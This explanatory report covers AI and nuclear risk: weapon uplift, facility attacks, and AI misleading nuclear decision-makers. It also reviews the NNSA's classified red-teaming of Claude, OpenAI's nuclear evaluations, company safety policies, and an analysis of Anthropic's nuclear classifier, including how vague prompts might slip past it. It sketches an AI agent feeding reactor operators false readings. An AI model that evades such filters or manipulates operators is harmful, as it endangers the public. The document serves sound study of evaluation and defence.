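# Containment and mitigation measures for AI systems that could contribute to nuclear threats

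## How AI could add to nuclear danger, and what containment means

Nine states have nuclear weapons, and about thirty countries run nuclear power plants. For eighty years, governments have limited the danger from both, mostly by guarding nuclear material, vetting staff and building weapons that are hard to set off by accident. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now relevant to all of these safeguards. Two kinds of AI system matter most. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer questions and increasingly carry out long computer tasks by themselves. Narrower machine-learning systems sort satellite images or sensor readings.

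AI could add to nuclear danger in three ways. First, a model could help a person or state develop or acquire a nuclear or radiological weapon. Second, attackers could use AI against a nuclear facility, or AI installed in the facility could fail. Third, AI in warning, intelligence or planning systems could mislead the people who decide on nuclear use. A measure that addresses one of these dangers may not address the others. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining bomb parts would not prevent errors by AI in a missile-warning centre.

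### Help towards a weapon

In a hypothetical case, a government with no nuclear weapons, a modest budget and a few dozen engineers wants to enrich uranium where inspectors will not look. The engineers save a year by asking a commercial model to explain the open literature, suggest why a test keeps failing, and sort promising lines of work from dead ends.

Whether that year matters depends on what the programme lacks most, which is usually not basic information. Ankit Panda, a nuclear-policy scholar, writes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the Manhattan Project's scientists knew even before the first test in 1945 that the bomb had no essential "secret" to keep. The scarce ingredient is fissile material, whose atoms can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice that means plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched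 uranium. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, which a weapons programme has to separate from the much more common uranium-238 using specialised equipment. International inspectors spend much of their effort keeping count of fissile material. The programme also needs people who can build and test things reliably, and part of their knowledge is tacit, learned by practice and never written down. A chatbot cannot supply fissile material, and it can probably supply only part of the tacit skill.

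Specialists use *uplift* to mean the extra ability a person gains from an AI model beyond what their other tools give them. A model that repeats a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The same model may give a novice a lot of uplift without adding to the nuclear danger, if the novice has no way to get fissile material.

The worrying kind of help is help with the material itself. For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts, several of whom feared that AI combined with advanced manufacturing would make secret enrichment easier. AI might make tacit knowledge more accessible, or speed up research by ruling out dead ends. A secret plant can also be small, because a year's fuel for one large power reactor takes many times the enrichment work that a single weapon does. But the same experts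 stressed how hard it is to create and maintain a weapons enterprise. The study deliberately excluded uplift to low-capability actors, so it is weak evidence about terrorists, whatever it suggests about states.

Established nuclear powers have more to gain from AI than newcomers do. Austin Long, a nuclear-policy specialist at MIT, argues in the Federation of American Scientists volume that AI speeds up weapon design where designers already have large stores of data on how weapons perform. This favours the United States first, and perhaps Russia, Britain and France. China may be an exception because it has the computing resources but less test data, so new data could advance its designs quickly. In June 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA 2026), which maintains the American stockpile, announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that went from design to flight testing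 on a much shortened schedule with the help of AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. Because the NNSA already had the other resources it needed, this is weak evidence about what a newcomer could do.

A radiological device, or "dirty bomb", scatters radioactive material, with ordinary explosives or by other means, without a nuclear chain reaction. It is easier to make than a nuclear weapon because hospitals and industry use suitable radioactive sources. It is also less harmful. It can contaminate an area, require an expensive clean-up, spread fear and cause some casualties, whereas a nuclear explosion can destroy a city. As with nuclear weapons, the main defence is controlling the material.

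### Attack on a facility, or failure inside one

A group could direct an AI agent at the office network of a nuclear power plant. The agent could find a previously unknown flaw, work its way to the systems that operators use to monitor the reactor, and feed those systems false readings during a fault. An AI monitoring tool could also mislead operators by accident. After learning from years of normal operation, it might mistake the first sign of a failing pump for sensor noise, and the operators might trust it.

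Both scenarios are hypothetical, but the hacking ability behind the first one exists. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown software flaws. Whether such an ability would carry over to a reactor's control systems depends in large part on how well the plant isolates them.

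Interest in using AI inside nuclear facilities is also growing. A National Academies webinar notice, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, lists monitoring nuclear materials and facilities among the possible uses, along with the risks of relying on AI for security. In July 2026, the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious system, meant to control reactors from design through decommissioning. Zaremba (2026), in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?*, points out that large language models are opaque, while nuclear safety requires that people can see why a system acts as it does.

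The fuel in a power reactor is far too weakly enriched to explode like a bomb. The dangers are a release of radioactivity and, at sites that hold weapons-usable material, theft of the scarcest ingredient of a bomb.

### Misleading the people who decide

Nuclear command, control and communications, or *NC3*, is the set of sensors, networks, procedures and people through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds nuclear use. The American system is the best documented. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, count more than 250 components, which successive programmes added over decades without a single design. Put simply, it works like this:

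1. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch within minutes of lift-off, and ground radars then track the missile in flight.
2. Computers and analysts combine the sensor data with intelligence about the possible attacker.
3. Officers confer by voice with the sensor sites to check that the warning is valid.
4. A senior commander judges how likely it is that an attack is in progress.
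5. An emergency conference passes that judgement to the President, who confers with advisers and alone can authorize nuclear use.
6. If the President orders a strike, the military sends a coded and authenticated emergency action message to the crews of missiles, submarines and bombers.

Harvey (2024), in *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century*, adds the task of keeping control of whatever forces survive an attack. Designers have to meet an "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the President orders it, and must never go off by accident or without that order. The system guards against false alarms mainly by looking for two independent sources that rely on different physics, such as infrared and radar (US Department of Defense, *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*).

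All this has to happen within about half an hour if the missile is intercontinental, and in less time between neighbours. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) cites an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, who said that during the May 2025 conflict with India, Pakistan had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming Indian cruise missile carried a nuclear warhead. Such short deadlines create an incentive to automate.

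In one scenario, two nuclear powers are in a crisis, and one has put its forces on alert. The other's satellite detects an ambiguous flash. An AI tool combines the flash with intelligence about the alert and reports a probable launch. A second tool turns that report into a fluent briefing with options. The president, who has ten minutes to decide, reads the briefing and believes it. The president still controls the decision but is making it with wrong information.

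Long suggests that AI could usefully combine sensor data with intelligence on an adversary's readiness, which is generally sensible. But the system would then give more weight to the same flash in a crisis than on a quiet day, so false alarms could cluster when they are most dangerous.

A false alarm, or *false positive*, is a report of an attack or other danger that is not there. A *false negative* is a real danger that the system misses. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, unless the system improves. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko warning system reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. Modern AI might do better than Oko, but it would have almost no real examples to learn from, because there have been few nuclear crises and no large-scale nuclear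 attack. Developers would need synthetic data, made up of invented examples, and Shaw and colleagues report one expert's warning that this would take great care.

Most proposals would use AI for *decision support*, where software gathers, interprets or recommends while a person decides, and would not let it launch weapons. With a *human in the loop*, the system cannot act until a person selects and authorizes the action. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself and a person can step in to stop it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions on nuclear use, according to Scale AI's *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026), but Su and colleagues show that states do not agree on what such control means. Even where a person is in control, they may suffer from *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough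 checking. Several of the experts whom Shaw and colleagues interviewed feared "good decisions based on bad information". One of them thought a polished AI briefing could make a president think subordinates had already weighed its contents.

Public information about how far AI has been integrated into these systems is incomplete. American early warning is already semi-automated, and Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, says AI could improve how the system processes, verifies and presents information. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, report that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, though work on the cybersecurity of NC3 continues. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), emphasizes instead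 that integration is under way and the safety frameworks for it are missing. These accounts are compatible, since integration could be proceeding even if it is a low priority.

### Containment and mitigation

*Containment* means limiting what a system can access, output or trigger. Examples include disconnecting a computer from outside networks, filtering a chatbot's responses, and requiring a human's codes for a launch. *Mitigation* means lowering the likelihood of a failure or the harm it does, such as by adding a second, independent sensor or training officers to question a computer's warning even when it is displayed with high confidence.

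*Red teaming* is having experts test a system by trying to make it fail or do harm. It shows developers where containment is weak but doesn't itself contain the system. A *nuclear classifier* is an AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign with regard to nuclear weapons, like the one Anthropic developed with the NNSA. *Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model without its provider's filters. A *fail-safe review* is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of how well nuclear systems are protected against accidental, inadvertent or unauthorized use. A *firebreak* is a technical or procedural barrier that stops an AI-enabled action from leading to nuclear escalation.

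| Measure | Type | Pathway it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for uplift, with red teaming | Mitigation | Help towards a weapon |
| Filtering requests with a classifier | Containment | Help towards a weapon |
| Guarding model weights, isolating computers | Containment | All three |
| Protecting plants and their control systems | Both | Attack on or failure in a facility |
| Human authorization of nuclear use | Containment | Misled decisions |
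| A numerical limit on the risk of accidental launch | Mitigation | Misled decisions |
| Fail-safe reviews and firebreaks | Both | Misled decisions |

Containment is easier when someone stands between the user and the system, such as a company that runs a model on its own computers and can refuse requests. In a warning centre, the dangerous output is information, which the centre exists to pass on. Keeping a human in the loop stops the system from launching weapons itself, but it does not stop a bad briefing from influencing the people who decide, so this pathway relies more on mitigation.

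### What to worry about most

Experts disagree about which risk should take priority. Some put proliferation first, especially the chance that AI makes enriched uranium easier to obtain, while others fear miscalculation in a crisis. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could bring on a nuclear war by amplifying leaders' blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming them with information. A panelist at the Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that diplomacy and other slow human channels give a crisis time to ease, and that faster systems can take that time away.

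Long doubts that AI adds much to either danger. Long argues that without test data and modelling, AI is unlikely to change who gets the bomb or how fast arsenals grow, and that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with that of today's semi-automated warning systems. But Long places AI that advises a president, and AI that redesigns an attack as it unfolds, towards the risky end of the range. The AI companies' record is partly consistent with Long's doubts about proliferation. Several companies have restricted models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices, but Herzog and colleagues note that the weapons in question were chemical or biological.

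The camps are partly addressing different questions. Long's argument about proliferation concerns weapon design, while the experts who worry most are thinking of enrichment, where data from old nuclear tests are irrelevant. Long also compares one warning system with another. Slovic and Lin are concerned with how a leader thinks after a warning arrives, and more accurate sensors would help with only part of that.

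On present evidence, there seem to be fewer obstacles to AI worsening a nuclear crisis than to AI helping someone build a bomb. The missiles, warning networks and short deadlines already exist, whereas a would-be bomb-maker with a capable chatbot still lacks fissile material. This assessment could change if tests showed models solving the practical engineering problems of enrichment, not just explaining the physics.

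## Testing whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon

To test whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, experts ask it for help with the steps of a weapons programme, check its answers, and judge how much uplift they give. A company can hire people to do most of this for chemistry or biology. It can also hire people to ask the nuclear questions, but it will struggle to find anyone who is both able to check the answers and free to do so.

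Suppose a model gives a plausible explanation for why an enrichment machine keeps failing. A university physicist can judge whether it fits the open literature. Most people who know whether it is correct hold security clearances and could go to prison for telling the company. A company testing alone may therefore dismiss a correct answer because nothing published supports it, or be alarmed by a wrong answer because it is fluent, without noticing the mistake.

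### Why the answer key is secret

In the United States, nuclear weapons information is secret by default, while most other government secrets exist because an official decided to classify them. Congress created a category called *Restricted Data* in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and kept it in the 1954 Act that replaced it. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified them. The definition makes no exception for data from outside the government, so read literally, it covers a weapons principle that a physicist works out alone at home. Lawyers call such information "born secret".

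The government took that reading to court in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The journalist Howard Morland had no security clearance and had written it from unclassified documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government argued that the article still contained Restricted Data, and in March a federal judge, Robert Warren, ordered the magazine not to publish it. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in its November issue. No appeal court ruled on the merits, so it is still unsettled whether the government can treat as secret what a private person works out from public sources.

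Morland's method resembles what a language model does when someone asks it to combine information from the open literature. If the model's answer were accurate enough, it could arguably count as Restricted Data, even though nobody at the company had seen a secret document. The company's logs would then contain Restricted Data, and uncleared employees would have read it. No one knows how a court would treat this, but a cautious company has a reason to stop its own test early, since the legal risk grows with the quality of the answers.

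The rule covers uranium enrichment as well as bomb design, because both fall under Restricted Data. Companies enrich uranium commercially and the general principles are public, but most of the details that make an enrichment machine run well for years are not. The company is therefore least able to check a model's answers on the topic where AI help might matter most.

### Taking the model to the examiners

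In April 2024 Anthropic tried a way round this, which was to take its model to people who already had the answers. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) and a later account by Anthropic itself describe roughly these steps:

1. Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing provider, to prepare its Claude models for government use, and made one available in a Top Secret computing environment. The company believed this was a first for a leading AI model.
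2. Specialists from the NNSA red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet there, looking for ways that people could misuse it, including to develop weapons. They later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model that Anthropic had released that June.
3. After about a year, the NNSA drew on this work to write a list of risk indicators, features that help to tell a conversation about weapons development from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.
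4. The NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to give the list to Anthropic.
5. Anthropic's staff used the list to build a nuclear classifier, which the company announced in August 2025.

The fourth step matters because even the questions in a nuclear test can be sensitive, since they show which problems the government's experts think are hard. By handing over indicators, the NNSA could tell the company what a worrying conversation looks like without revealing which of the model's answers were right.

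Anthropic did not disclose how the models did in the test, citing the sensitivity of the findings, though it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that these could run their own tests. There is no public figure for how often the models gave useful help, or with what. Anthropic went on to build a filter, which it could have done because the NNSA found something alarming or, equally, as a precaution after the NNSA found nothing.

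Anthropic also had commercial reasons to take part. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) describes the partnership's purpose as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, and AI companies were competing hard for government contracts at the time. The company's interest in the exercise going well is one more reason to make some of the results public, though it does not make the testing worse, since NNSA staff did the probing.

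The arrangement is also fragile. In November 2024 Axios questioned whether such partnerships would outlast the change of president. In August 2025 Anthropic said that it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations, but in early 2026 the company and the Pentagon disagreed over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use it for weapons without human involvement or for mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use. Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, reported that March that President Trump had told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company and all its uses of the technology, but did not say whether the red teaming would continue.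 Although unrelated to nuclear proliferation, the dispute put at risk the only publicly known programme for testing whether Claude could help a proliferator.

The US government has since set up a broader voluntary programme for testing AI models. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, has a key role in it, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The NSA's deputy director did not say which companies take part. The agency has extensive experience with classified computing, but it specialises in codes and communications. To test whether a model could help build a nuclear weapon, it would still need weapons scientists from the Department of Energy to assess the model's answers.

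### What OpenAI could learn without secrets

In 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, tested its o1 model as far as it could with unclassified material. It used nine screened experts and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one of 222 on general nuclear topics and one of 87 that needed expert knowledge. A few months later it repeated the exercise on a smaller model and described that test in the *o3-mini system card*. A system card is the report on abilities and safety tests that a company publishes with a new model.

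For OpenAI's test of o3-mini, a contractor recruited ten radiological and nuclear experts, who had to pass a screening that included a 20-question quiz on OpenAI's risk levels. They tested a version of the model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse dangerous requests, so that refusals would not hide its capabilities. The experts looked for ways it could help with a weapon and rated each conversation. Of 123 conversations, they rated 61 low risk, 54 medium and 8 high. Other experts then reviewed the eight high-risk conversations and downgraded all of them. OpenAI also ran the same prompts on the version it planned to release, which mostly refused.

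The downgrading could mean that the first raters were overcautious. But all these experts worked without classified information, so on some questions neither the first rater nor the reviewers could know who was right. OpenAI concluded that the released model could not meaningfully help anyone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon, but added that this conclusion was "limited by what we can test" and that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy.

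Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote both sets of questions. The larger set covers subjects such as reactor physics, detection and enrichment. The smaller one requires calculations, links between fields and some tacit knowledge. The o3-mini model did about as well as o1 on the larger set and about 10% worse on the smaller one. Such sets are easy to rerun on each new model, and a sudden jump in scores would be a useful warning. They are poor evidence about uplift, though, because the model only has to recognise the right answer in a list of options, which an engineer with a broken machine doesn't have.

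Measuring uplift means comparing people who have the model with people who do not. OpenAI tried something similar for biology. Seven experts spent a week answering long questions on biological threats with o3-mini's help, and all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. The nuclear section of the o3-mini system card reports no equivalent test. It has three evaluations, compared with ten for chemical and biological weapons, which OpenAI prioritized because it considered them the catastrophic risk with the lowest barriers to entry.

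OpenAI then ran the two nuclear question sets on deep research, a tool that browses the web at length before it answers. If the answers to a test are online, a model that browses can look them up and score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI therefore relied on unpublished questions. Looking up answers is less of a problem in a nuclear test than it might seem, because a proliferator would not care whether the model reasoned its way to a correct answer or found it on an obscure web page.

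OpenAI's newer system cards put other dangers first. The summary of the card for the GPT-5.6 models gives ratings for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) opens by reporting that the model had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking. Nuclear weapons have no such rating because of a choice OpenAI made in 2025.

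### What the companies' policies require

In early 2025 OpenAI still rated chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk together. The second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), published that April, split them into two groups. Biological and chemical weapons became a "tracked category", meaning that a model that crosses the "High" threshold needs robust safeguards before OpenAI will release it. Nuclear and radiological weapons became a "research category", which has no threshold. For this category, OpenAI commits to working out how the harm might happen, developing better tests, and publishing summaries where feasible.

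A risk has to meet five conditions before OpenAI tracks it:

- There is a plausible route from the AI ability to severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.
- Nobody could do the same thing, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm is immediate, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

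A nuclear explosion in a city would plainly meet the third and fifth criteria. The obstacle seems to be measurement. OpenAI describes research categories as abilities that either need more work before anyone can measure them rigorously or don't directly cause harm, and only the first description fits nuclear weapons. If a model could significantly help someone build a nuclear weapon undetected, OpenAI plans to heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

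OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new laws in California and the European Union, puts the four kinds of weapon back into one category. It also covers much smaller disasters than the older document, starting at 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A dirty bomb might reach that threshold through clean-up costs alone, though it would probably fall short of the older one. However, the upper two of the framework's three risk tiers describe only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that the expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material and special equipment are hard to get, and that weapons development therefore "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

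Anthropic's policy has moved in a similar direction. In March 2025 the company added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme develop CBRN weapons, a case close to that of the government with a few dozen engineers and a hidden enrichment plant. It rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons. One covers models that could help people with basic technical training make known weapons, and the other covers models that could replace the scarce experts a well-funded team would need to make new ones.

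Nuclear weapons work could still fall under another Anthropic threshold, for AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields that affect international security. Anthropic gives weapons development as an example of such a field. For now, it evaluates models against this threshold only on AI research, partly because that is easier to assess. Anthropic must also publish regular risk reports on its models, but may redact parts to comply with national security restrictions. Outside reviewers get a fuller version, but it excludes material that Anthropic cannot legally share, which would presumably include any classified nuclear findings.

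The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework kept a single threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. xAI wrote in its *Grok 4 model card* (2025) that it did not evaluate the model's radiological or nuclear capabilities and considered the risk generally low because existing controls against proliferation are strong.

The companies thus have two reasons, not equally good, for giving nuclear weapons less attention. The first is that fissile material is hard to get, which justifies spending more effort on biology, where a novice faces fewer physical obstacles. But this barrier matters much less for a state that already has some material or wants the model's help making it. The second reason is that a company cannot study the question properly without secret information. This does not show that the risk is small. If anything, it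 strengthens the case for tests like the NNSA's, but none of these policies makes such a test a condition of releasing a model.

### What a negative result would prove

In 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the AI industry, raised a more basic doubt about the NNSA exercise. Anthropic presumably had no nuclear secrets to train Claude on. If the NNSA's staff probed the model and got nothing dangerous out of it, that was most likely because it contained nothing dangerous. Such a result would not show that the probing was thorough, and Khlaaf argued that it was a weak foundation for a monitoring tool. Anthropic replied that much of its safety work is building safeguards in advance for risks that future models may bring.

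The reply reasonably defends the filter but does not answer the point about evidence. If the concern is future models, a clean result on Claude 3 Sonnet provides little evidence about them, which is roughly Khlaaf's point. However, the objection assumes that a model either absorbed dangerous knowledge in training or lacks it, and overlooks that a model might derive an answer from public material, as Morland did.

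*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) makes it harder than it was in 2024 to doubt that models can do substantial derivations. It tested AI agents, which are models with access to tools such as a programming environment, on 50 unpublished research problems collected from specialists across theoretical physics. The agents received no hints. A typical problem applies a known technique to a case that nobody has published, and would take a world expert about a day or less to solve. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 final answers right, for less than $3 a problem, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46.

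When the researchers ran every agent without web access, Astra's score fell to 46 and Opus's stayed at 46, although many of the problems depend on formulas from specialist papers. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did much worse, but with web access DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still solved 27 problems and GLM 5.3 solved 21.

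These results weaken the reassuring part of Khlaaf's argument. A model that has absorbed the open literature and can extend published calculations to new cases may produce information that was never in its training data, so the absence of secret documents from that data offers less protection than it did. The results also make a test like the NNSA's more informative, because it can now detect what a model works out as well as what it reproduces from its training data. The test results from 2024 and 2025 now look dated, however, because what the NNSA learned about Claude 3.5 Sonnet may not hold for a system like Astra.

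None of the benchmark's eleven themes is nuclear engineering, so a score of 49 out of 50 does not measure ability at weapons work. Every problem also came from an expert who had already turned a vague question into a precise one with a checkable answer, a step that Chandra and colleagues stress comes late in real research. In their experience, which they admit they cannot quantify, current agents are poor at changing direction when a problem proves too hard and still need human experts to guide them. A secret enrichment programme would face many badly posed problems, and it would have to build its machines to find out whether they worked.

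The one problem that every agent failed required finding an equation that would produce a given curve, which meant reasoning backwards from an effect to its cause. Engineers do the same when they try to work out why a machine is vibrating. One question is weak evidence that agents struggle with this kind of reasoning, particularly since its wording involved some wordplay, but a serious nuclear test should contain many problems of this type.

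Grading only final answers may also overstate what models can do. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on theoretical physics, using rubrics that covered the separate parts of each problem. On 63 problems that asked for a derivation of a published result, the models completely solved between 49% and 68%. On 43 problems that changed the theoretical conditions and asked what followed, they completely solved between 19% and 74% without outside materials. Tools helped most of the models complete more of the second group, but conceptual errors and missing arguments remained. Differences in models or problems may partly explain why these scores differ from Chandra and colleagues'. An incomplete argument is a bigger problem for someone building a weapon than it is on a benchmark, because the builder has no answer key.

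Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of Astra's answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts, they found that the experts' solutions, which served as the answer key, contained subtle errors and the model had been right. In a test of whether a model can help build a nuclear weapon, only specialists with security clearances could catch such a mistake. The eight conversations in OpenAI's test whose ratings were lowered from high risk never had such a check.

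To strengthen the test beyond running a model in a classified cloud, the NNSA, or a similar agency in another country, would have to repeat it for each major new model, including open-weight ones, and set practical troubleshooting tasks alongside physics questions. It would also have to compare engineers who use the model with engineers who do not. Most of the results would stay secret, but the agency could publish which models it had tested and whether any gave significant help, which is more than the public knows about the tests so far.

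## Detecting and blocking requests for nuclear weapons help

A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep checking for misuse after releasing it. Software scans users' requests and the model's answers, and can block an answer or flag a suspicious conversation for review. The best-documented filter of this kind for nuclear weapons is the classifier Anthropic built from the NNSA's risk indicators after a year of classified red teaming.

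A classifier has to judge the conversation as a whole. Searching for suspicious words would work poorly, because "enrichment" turns up in conversations about flour and after-school clubs, and "plutonium" in history homework, while a serious request may contain neither word. A student, a hospital laboratory technician or someone at a secret enrichment plant could ask the same question about a centrifuge, and only the rest of the conversation may show who is asking.

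### Building a filter without sharing secrets

Developers usually build such a filter by collecting real conversations and asking experts to label them. Neither side could do its half of that here. Anthropic had to protect its users' data, and the NNSA could not reveal classified information to explain why a conversation was worrying. Anthropic considered this a harder problem than the technical work. Its solution was to test the classifier on *synthetic* prompts, which staff generated for the purpose:

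1. Along with its list of indicators, the NNSA gave Anthropic some example prompts.
2. Using these examples, Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams generated more than 300 test prompts, some concerning and some benign. A company spokesperson told the news site FedScoop that this was to protect privacy, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
3. They ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the classifier's labels against the right ones.
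4. They adjusted the classifier in response to the NNSA's comments and repeated the cycle.
5. Anthropic switched the classifier on for a percentage of Claude's live traffic, as an experiment.

The arrangement let the NNSA correct the classifier without seeing any real conversations. But the NNSA supplied both the indicators and the examples behind the test prompts, so the test mostly measured how well the classifier had captured the NNSA's idea of a worrying conversation. Although that idea is probably the best available, a route to a weapon that the NNSA's staff had not thought of would be missing from both the classifier and the test. Anthropic also did not say whether it used new prompts after each round of adjustment. If it reused old ones, the final scores would be somewhat inflated.

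Anthropic published neither the indicators nor the classifier's inner workings. This is sensible, since knowing the indicators would help people evade the classifier, but outsiders have only a few summary figures with which to evaluate it.

### What the test results show

In the test, the classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms, and 96.2% of all its labels were correct. It labelled the other 5.2% of harmful prompts benign. Axios first reported this figure as the share of benign conversations labelled harmful, and later corrected it. A missed request could help a weapons programme, while a false alarm affects someone who did nothing wrong.

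Anthropic did not say how many of its test prompts were harmful and how many were benign, but the split can be estimated from its figures. (The calculations from here on are not Anthropic's.) There were no false alarms, so every error was a missed harmful prompt. Errors made up 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the prompts were harmful (3.8/5.2), or between 71% and 75% allowing for rounding in the published figures. Out of 300 prompts, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign.

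The classifier therefore missed about 11 harmful prompts. Given the sample size, its true detection rate on similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. But Anthropic described the synthetic prompts as clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges. People with something to hide will write less clear prompts, so the detection rate is better evidence of how well the classifier catches careless users than of how well it would catch a determined state.

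The absence of false alarms is limited evidence of a low false-alarm rate, because the test included only about 81 benign prompts. According to the *rule of three*, if something has not happened in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because the chance of no false alarm in n prompts is (1 − p)^n, where p is the true false-alarm rate, which falls to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. For 81 prompts, the limit is about 3.7%. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would have about a one in twenty chance of passing this test without an error.

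Whether 3.7% would be a problem depends on how rare real misuse is. Nobody outside Anthropic knows, and the company says only that nuclear conversations of any kind are rare. If one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a million conversations would contain ten harmful ones. The classifier would detect nine or ten of these, and the false alarms would come from the other 999,990 conversations.

| Harmless conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million | Real detections per million | Chance that a flag is real |
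|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 110 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 or 10 | about 1 in 2 |

This is the *base-rate* problem, which also affects medical screening and missile warning. When the target is very rare, even a small error rate makes most alarms false. The 96% accuracy figure is almost no guide to what share of alarms would be false in real use, because nearly three quarters of the test prompts were harmful and almost no real conversations are.

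The top row of the table is too pessimistic in one respect. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, the subjects the classifier has to tell apart from weapons work. Most people use Claude for things like code and emails, which a nuclear classifier is unlikely to flag. If one conversation in 1,000 touches on anything nuclear, and all the false alarms come from those conversations, a 3.7% error rate produces 37 false alarms per million conversations. The company can manage that number, but all 37 fall on people with an ordinary interest in nuclear matters.

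The classifier's real false alarm rate could easily be measured from live traffic. Nearly every real conversation is harmless, so the share that the classifier flags is close to that rate. Invented prompts cannot settle the question because, by the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.01% would take 30,000 harmless prompts without one false alarm, far more than the NNSA's staff could be expected to check. Anthropic must have known the flagged share within days of switching the classifier on, and could have published it without revealing any nuclear secrets, but said only that the classifier performed well.

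### Reviewing flagged conversations together

Anthropic handles false alarms with a second stage it calls *hierarchical summarization*. Software reviews several flagged conversations together, which provides context that each one lacks by itself.

Soon after the classifier went live, it began flagging conversations that were only about current events in the Middle East. Anthropic did not name the events, but Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, two months before the company's announcement. A classifier given only a single exchange may flag a question about how deep an enrichment hall lies or how close Iran was to a bomb. When the second stage reviewed many such conversations together, it correctly identified them as discussions of the news.

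The episode exposes weaknesses in both the classifier and the calculation above. The rule of three assumes that the test prompts resemble what people will ask and that the error rate stays constant. Neither assumption holds after a big news event, because more people ask about nuclear weapons and they ask in ways the test didn't cover. False alarms then arrive in clumps, as they might in an AI warning system that weighs intelligence about a crisis, and a genuine attempt in the same week would be in a longer queue.

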